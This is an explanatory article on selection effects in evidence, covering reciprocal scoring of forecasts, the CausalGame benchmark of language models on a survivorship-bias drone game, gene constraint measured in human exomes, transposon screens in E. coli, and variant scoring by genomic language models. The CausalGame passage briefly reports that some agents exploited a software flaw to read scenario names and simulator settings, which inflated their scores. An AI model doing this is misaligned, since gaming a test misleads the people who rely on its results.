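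The last step in such a tree stays untested. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of nuclear war at 10%, but one thinks such a war has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone and the other thinks 1 in 1,000. Their estimates of extinction are 1% and 0.01%, but they will get the same score on the question about war. If the war happens, the final step can be scored only if someone survives, and then the second forecaster will score better even if the first forecaster's estimate was right.

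Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose that teams exchange explanations. An explanation would earn credit if it moved the other team's forecasts closer to the truth on questions whose answers become known. This can show which team reasons well about wars or pandemics in general, and therefore whose view of the last step deserves more weight.

A third approach scores forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Anyone who expects the others to work hard and report their best estimates has an incentive to do the same. The scores are available immediately, and a forecast of 0% no longer automatically scores best.

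An answer given without research can still win if everyone settles on it. In an example from the 2021 paper, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they get a prize only if their numbers match. All three can say 0 without doing any work, and none of them gains by changing their answer alone. If the other two know that one forecaster always does careful research, they have to do the research too to match. The method therefore depends on recruiting people who care about the truth and preventing them from colluding.

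The researchers tested it on ten questions with real answers, about things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes. Another competed to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The third was told that prizes would go to people drawn at random.

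| Median error (lower is better) | Best single estimate | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for matching real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Trying to match the panel worked about as well as trying to match reality, and slightly worse when the score covered the whole range of values people thought possible. But the superforecasters were competing for prizes for accuracy on the real outcomes, so reality still anchored the forecasts that others tried to match. Forecasts about extinction have no such anchor. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, makes a similar point in saying that the experiment was closer to another method, proper proxy scoring.

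In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight. But nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that governments did not adopt, so the study shows how to use the method without establishing that its answers are right.

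The 2022 report acknowledges that agreement between teams may reflect a shared mistake. A forecaster with good private reasons to put the risk of extinction at 10% will score better by saying 1% if the other team will say 1%. Language models could be especially prone to shared mistakes, since models trained on largely the same text may agree for the same bad reason. Reciprocal scoring removes the reward for saying 0%, but it cannot give forecasters information about extinction that none of them had.

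### Whether models notice a filter in their data

A model that has read about survivorship bias may still fail to recognise it in unfamiliar data. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests this with a game that resembles Wald's problem. The model designs drones by dividing protection among parts such as the engine, the wings and the antenna. In most versions it can consult records of earlier flights, but the instructions don't mention that these records cover only drones that came back. It can then fly 200 drones in up to ten batches and see how many survive before submitting one design for a fleet of 1,000.

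In one group of games, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms destroy many antennas, and drones that have lost theirs are harder to detect, so most drones that return have damaged antennas. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected, and about 82% of the fleet survives. Seeing the damage can tempt a designer to protect the antenna instead, but the popular moral of the bomber story, that damage on survivors marks the parts that don't need armour, happens to be right here.

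Chen and colleagues ran 30 models on 14 versions of the game. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 52% for designs chosen at random and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. When models acted over many turns, average survival was 63.8% in games with selective records and 72.5% in games without them.

For the strongest models, the effect of selection was probably smaller than these averages suggest. Fewer than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's drones survived in the two games, out of 14, where conditions change between the trial flights and the final fleet. In the six antenna games, its survival rate averaged 79%, close to the optimum. Two of the games have matching versions with and without the selection. For the nine models with the highest overall scores, removing the selection raised survival by only about 3 percentage points on average, and in five of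 the 18 comparisons survival fell. With only three runs of each game, the differences for individual models mean little. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors.

A good design did not show that a model had understood the game. Graders gave the models' written explanations of their designs credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 tried a design with little protection for the antenna, and 70% of the drones survived, but it then submitted a design with twice as much protection there. More time to reason made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest.

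A flaw in the game's software let some models in early runs find the name of the scenario they were playing. These names contain phrases such as "antenna trap", so the flaw gave an unplanned test of how much a warning helps. Survival in those runs was 18.5 percentage points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues hid the names. GLM-5.1's survival rate was 94% instead of 66%. Some agents had also looked up the simulator's settings, so the name may not explain the whole gain. Still, the models evidently knew how to avoid the trap much more often than they noticed it without a warning.

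## Inferring lethal mutations from the genomes of the living

Researchers sequence genomes only from people who have lived long enough to give a sample, so no sample contains a mutation that always kills in the womb. Geneticists can still work out which mutations are probably deadly, because they know roughly how often each kind arises. They use that rate to predict how many mutations there should be, as Wald used the area of each part of an aircraft to predict how many hits it should have.

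### Counting the variants that should be there

Most of the genes discussed here carry instructions for making a protein, and people normally have two copies of each, one from each parent. Some mutations break a copy, for instance by cutting the protein short. Others, called synonymous mutations, change the DNA without changing the protein and are mostly harmless.

A DNA letter's chance of mutating depends largely on which letter it is and which letters surround it. Researchers use these chances to calculate how many different gene-breaking variants a sample of genomes should contain if breaking the gene did no harm. A gene with far fewer than expected is called "constrained", meaning that people with a broken copy tend to die early or have fewer children.

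In *Analysis of protein-coding genetic variation in 60,706 humans*, Lek, Karczewski and colleagues (2016) checked the calculation on synonymous variants, where the predicted and observed numbers should match. The correlation across genes was 0.98.

The missing variants are easiest to see at sites that mutate unusually often. Karczewski, Francioli and colleagues (2020), in *The mutational constraint spectrum quantified from variation in 141,456 humans*, looked at the most mutable sites in 125,748 people and found 85% of the possible synonymous changes but only 52% of the possible changes that cut a protein short. If both kinds arise equally often at these sites, more than a third of the expected protein-shortening variants were missing.

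For a single gene, the strength of the evidence depends on the expected number. The first two genes in this table are invented, and the figures for the third, GBA, come from *GBA3*, an article about a related gene.

| | Long gene | Short gene | GBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-breaking variants expected | 100 | 2 | 27.3 |
| Found | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Found, as a share of expected | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Highest plausible share | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.80 |

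If breaking a gene were harmless, the chance of finding no broken copies would be about e^(−n), where n is the expected number of broken copies. For the short gene that chance is 13.5%, so finding none is only weak evidence that breaking it is harmful. For the long gene it is less than 1 in 10^36.

The last row allows for chance. A gene whose true average is three variants per sample will show none about 5% of the time, so three is a reasonable upper limit for a gene that shows none. Dividing by the expected number gives 0.03 for the long gene and 1.5 for the short one. (Karczewski and colleagues used a slightly different calculation, which gives 1.34 for the short gene.) Geneticists call this upper limit LOEUF, and a low value is good evidence of constraint. A high value may mean that people tolerate losing the gene, or only that the gene is too short to judge.

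### From 60,000 people to 730,000

Lek and colleagues examined the exomes, the protein-coding parts of the genome, of 60,706 people and identified 3,230 genes that very probably belonged to a group with less than a tenth of the expected gene-breaking variants. These included virtually all the genes already known to cause severe disease when one copy is broken, but 72% of the 3,230 had no known link to any human disease.

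With twice as many people, Karczewski and colleagues could place genes on a continuous scale. The median gene had 48% of the expected variants, so most genes are at least moderately constrained. They also compared their scores with experiments on mice. The 389 genes for which losing one copy kills mouse embryos had an average LOEUF score of 0.49, compared with 0.96 for the rest. The mouse experiments are valuable evidence because they don't depend on which people lived to give a sample.

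Their data formed part of the Genome Aggregation Database, whose latest version covers 730,947 exomes. gnomAD (2026) recalculated the scores in March and now recommends calling a gene constrained if its LOEUF is below 0.45, up from 0.35. Of 17,063 genes, 2,556 meet this threshold, and 176 of those score below 0.15. The threshold had to rise because the method counts each variant once, however many people carry it. In a very large sample, most of the harmless variants at highly mutable sites have already been seen, while harmful ones are still appearing. The ratio therefore rises even though the genes matter as much as before, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

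A separate survey, *A deep catalogue of protein-coding variation in 983,578 individuals*, identified 3,988 genes as intolerant of a broken copy, including 86 that earlier work had judged tolerant.

Even extreme constraint doesn't prove that a broken copy is deadly, because a modest disadvantage that lasts for many generations can look much like a lethal one. If carriers have on average 10% fewer children than other people, a gene-breaking variant will have only 12% as many copies as a harmless one of the same age after 20 generations, and about 0.5% after 50.

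Constraint can also reveal deaths that medicine overlooks. Guez, Goodrich and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery*, point out that 35–39% of mouse genes are essential for development, but researchers have linked only 3% of human protein-coding genes to death before birth or in infancy. Doctors identify genetic diseases mainly in patients, so they can miss those that kill embryos very early.

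The gene MTOR is an example. An overactive version causes a known disorder, but Guez and colleagues found no human disease attributed to a broken copy, even though broken copies are much rarer than expected. Mice that lack both copies die as early embryos, but the comparison is imperfect because the human data mostly reflect the loss of one.

All these counts depend on recognising which variants really break a gene, and survival helps with this too. In CACNA1A, a gene linked to severe neurological disorders, a supposedly gene-breaking variant found in about ten people is probably harmless. Guez and colleagues used such cases to improve the software that identifies gene-breaking variants, then tested it on 329 variants that experts had checked by hand. On its strict setting, 90% of the variants it accepted were genuine, compared with 66% for the older version, but it missed 28% of the genuine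 ones.

### Bacteria with no insertions

In bacteria, researchers can create the mutations themselves with a transposon, a piece of DNA that inserts itself into a genome more or less at random and usually disables the gene it lands in. A cell that loses an essential gene this way doesn't grow into a colony. *Microbial Primer* describes how researchers pool the colonies that do grow and sequence the DNA next to each transposon. If they never find an insertion in a gene, that gene is probably essential.

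Goodall, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *The Essential Genome of Escherichia coli K-12*, made about 3.7 million mutants of a common laboratory bacterium. They found insertions at 901,383 places in its DNA, or one for every 5.14 letters. They used the density of insertions in each gene to class 358 genes as essential, 3,793 as non-essential and 162 as unclear.

Some gaps will appear by chance. With insertions at 19.5% of positions, the chance that 75 particular positions in a row have none is 0.805⁷⁵, or about 1 in 11 million. But there are about 900,000 gaps between insertions, so one that long could still turn up somewhere. Goodall and colleagues estimated by simulation that this happens in about 5% of experiments. A researcher who ignored the number of gaps would call too many genes essential. Even this very dense experiment cannot determine whether the shortest gene, which has 45 letters,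 is essential.

Insertions were also less dense near the place where the bacterium finishes copying its DNA, at about 14% instead of 19.5%, so chance gaps are more likely there. Proteins attached to the DNA can block insertions too. A gene may also have few insertions because cells without it grow slowly, which Goodall and colleagues say is the most common reason.

The new list of essential genes shares 248 genes with both of two earlier lists, one of which was based on attempts to delete each gene separately. Another 81 genes appear only on the new list. The lists disagree on some genes because only part of the gene is essential. The bacterium needs only the first part of the gene *ftsK*, so insertions accumulate in the rest, and averaging over the whole gene hides their absence from the first part.

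Which genes are essential also depends on the cell's other genes. *Mutations that confer resistance to sodium azide* reports 336 essential genes in one strain of the same species and 451 after researchers deleted two other genes from it. The second experiment had fewer insertions, so some of the additional genes may have lacked insertions only by chance.

### Scoring a mutation by its probability

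AI models can look for missing mutations across many species at once. A protein language model trains on the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a text model trains on words. ESM-1v, which Meta released in 2021, learned to fill in hidden amino acids. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts the next letter of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained its larger version on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms.

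Nobody has to label any mutation as harmful during this training. To score one, researchers compare the probability that the model gives to the sequence with and without it:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

Suppose a protein model assigns a probability of 90% to the usual amino acid at some position and 0.1% to a replacement. The replacement's score is log(0.001/0.9), or about −6.8. A very negative score suggests that the replacement is harmful, because organisms with similar sequences rarely have it. For Evo 2, *Beyond the Black Box* describes comparing two stretches of 8,192 DNA letters that differ only in the mutation.

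This works because selection has already removed many harmful sequences from the training data, but a mutation can also be rare because it seldom arises. In a simplified case where each sequence arises and then either survives or doesn't, the first section's formula gives

P(mutated | S=1) / P(original | S=1) = [P(S=1 | mutated) / P(S=1 | original)] × [P(mutated) / P(original)]

where S=1 means that the sequence survived. The score is the logarithm of the left side, so it combines the effect on survival with how often the mutation arises. If two mutations are equally harmful but one arises ten times as often, its score will be about 2.3 higher. Gene constraint avoids this problem by dividing by the expected number. A language model's score contains no such correction.

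Ten related species may share a DNA letter because each needs it, or because they inherited it from a recent common ancestor and it has had too little time to change. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* presents a newer model that takes the species' family tree into account. It trains on aligned genomes of vertebrates, mammals and primates, and it outperformed earlier methods on a wide range of tests with human variants.

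A model also needs enough related sequences to learn from. Brixi and colleagues deliberately left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data. The model's scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect humans. On bacterial and human proteins, it was competitive with leading protein models of the same general type.

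### How well the scores predict harm

Guez and colleagues used the human database to test the older models. They took the 1% of amino-acid changes that each model rated most harmful and counted how many appeared in people. They found 39% of the number expected without selection for ESM-1v, and 28% for AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023. For gene-breaking variants, they found 55%. A faulty protein can evidently do more harm than a missing one, for example by interfering with the working copy.

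AlphaMissense was trained with information about which variants appear in human populations, so its figure is partly circular. The changes it rated least harmful were 16% more common than expected, which Guez and colleagues attribute to overfitting. ESM-1v showed no such excess, so its result is stronger evidence that changes absent in other species also tend to be absent in people.

Researchers more often test models on ClinVar, a public collection of variants that laboratories and experts have classified as harmful or harmless. Brixi and colleagues compared Evo 2 with other models on ClinVar and on laboratory data, without training it on labelled variants:

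| Test set | Variants | Evo 2's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ClinVar, single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA | 14,319 | Fourth, behind AlphaMissense, ESM-1b and GPN-MSA |
| ClinVar, other changes in protein-coding DNA | 1,236 | First |
| ClinVar, changes outside protein-coding DNA | 38,655 | First |
| SpliceVarDB, experiments on how cells process a gene's message | 4,950 | First |
| Laboratory tests of the gene BRCA1, all regions together | About 3,900 | First |

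The only human genome in Evo 2's training data was the standard reference genome, so it learned about these variants mainly from other species. It could also identify essential genes in bacteria from how much a mutation that cuts a gene's protein short lowered the sequence's probability.

*EVEE* describes a later classifier that was trained on ClinVar's labels and takes Evo 2's internal representation of a variant as input. It had an AUROC of 0.997 on 833,000 ClinVar variants, which means it rated a randomly chosen harmful variant as more likely to be harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Because the classifier learned from experts' judgements as well as from surviving sequences, its accuracy does not show how much can be learned from survivors alone.

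High scores on ClinVar can also mislead. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found that models score higher because harmful variants are more common in some parts of the genome than in others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two types of variant, and 90% of one type and 10% of the other are harmful. A model that recognises only the type will have an AUROC of 0.90, although it cannot distinguish harmful from harmless variants within either type. The labels also depend partly on survival, because experts rule out a variant as the cause of a severe disease if it is too common in databases such as gnomAD.

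Tests within one gene remove some of these advantages and pose the harder problem that a doctor usually faces when deciding about one patient's variant. *Beyond the Black Box* compared models on 39 variants of ACVRL1, a gene linked to a blood vessel disorder. AlphaMissense had an AUROC of 0.935, and the smaller version of Evo 2 had 0.708. On a larger set of 309 variants, Evo 2 scored 0.797, but only 13 of the variants were classed as probably harmless, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.92.

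### Harm that leaves no gap

Selection does little to remove variants whose harm comes after people have had their children. A broken copy of BRCA1 greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but Lek and colleagues estimated a probability of 0 that the gene is intolerant to a broken copy. Evo 2 can still recognise many variants that stop BRCA1 from working, probably because other species need the gene for reasons besides avoiding cancer late in life.

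Mutations that cause harm only when both copies of a gene are broken are also hard to detect. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of a gene is broken. A million people would carry 2,000 broken copies, but only about one person would have two. If that person dies childless, selection removes two of the 2,000 copies. GBA is such a gene, which is why it still had about half the expected variants.

A survey of 983,578 people found 4,848 genes for which at least one person had both copies broken. If the variants really break the gene, one such person directly shows that people can survive without it. To conclude that people can't survive without a gene, researchers need to know how many people with both copies broken they would expect to find if the loss weren't lethal. If one copy in 1,000 is broken and people mate at random, researchers would expect one such person in a million, so finding none among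 983,578 would not be surprising.

A mutation's absence is informative only if researchers know how often it should have occurred. They can get this rate wrong even with an enormous sample. The gene LZTR1 has 2.08 times as many gene-breaking variants as expected, an excess that Guez and colleagues trace to blood cells, which multiply when they lose the gene. Many of the variants probably arose in the blood during people's lives, so counting them reveals little about whether an embryo could survive with a broken copy.
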